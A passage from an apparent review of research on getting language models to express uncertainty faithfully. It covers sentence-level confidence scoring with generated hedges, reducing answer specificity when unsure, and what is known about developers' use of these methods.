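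Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, separate how much doubt a model expresses from how it words that doubt. They first train a model to give each sentence a confidence score that matches how consistently it would repeat the claim. The model also predicts how well its scores match that consistency, and better-than-average responses count for up to twice as much in training when the prediction is accurate. A second model then turns the scores into suitable hedges. Human evaluators preferred these hedges to the strongest alternative in 96 percent of comparisons, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

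The main target here is again the model's own consistency, so the model may not hedge an error it always repeats, although secondary rewards for correctness may help.

### Long answers and use by developers

Ellinger and Groh trained their models on questions about single facts and graded only the first sentence of each reply when testing them on new subjects. Whether such a model would write a less specific biography is unknown. Their training method would be hard to extend because, like DRAG, it has difficulty comparing drafts of a long text, and because answers about things other than dates and places often have no fixed order from specific to general. Liu and colleagues' method suits long texts better because it scores every sentence, but it only adds hedges. Ellinger and Groh propose combining the two approaches, so that a model would give the year and indicate its confidence in it.

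Little is publicly known about which of these methods developers use. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta took findings like theirs into account for Llama 3 by making sure the fine-tuning examples agreed with what the model had learned in pretraining. That removes one possible cause of guessing, but it does not teach a model to give only the year when it is unsure of the day.
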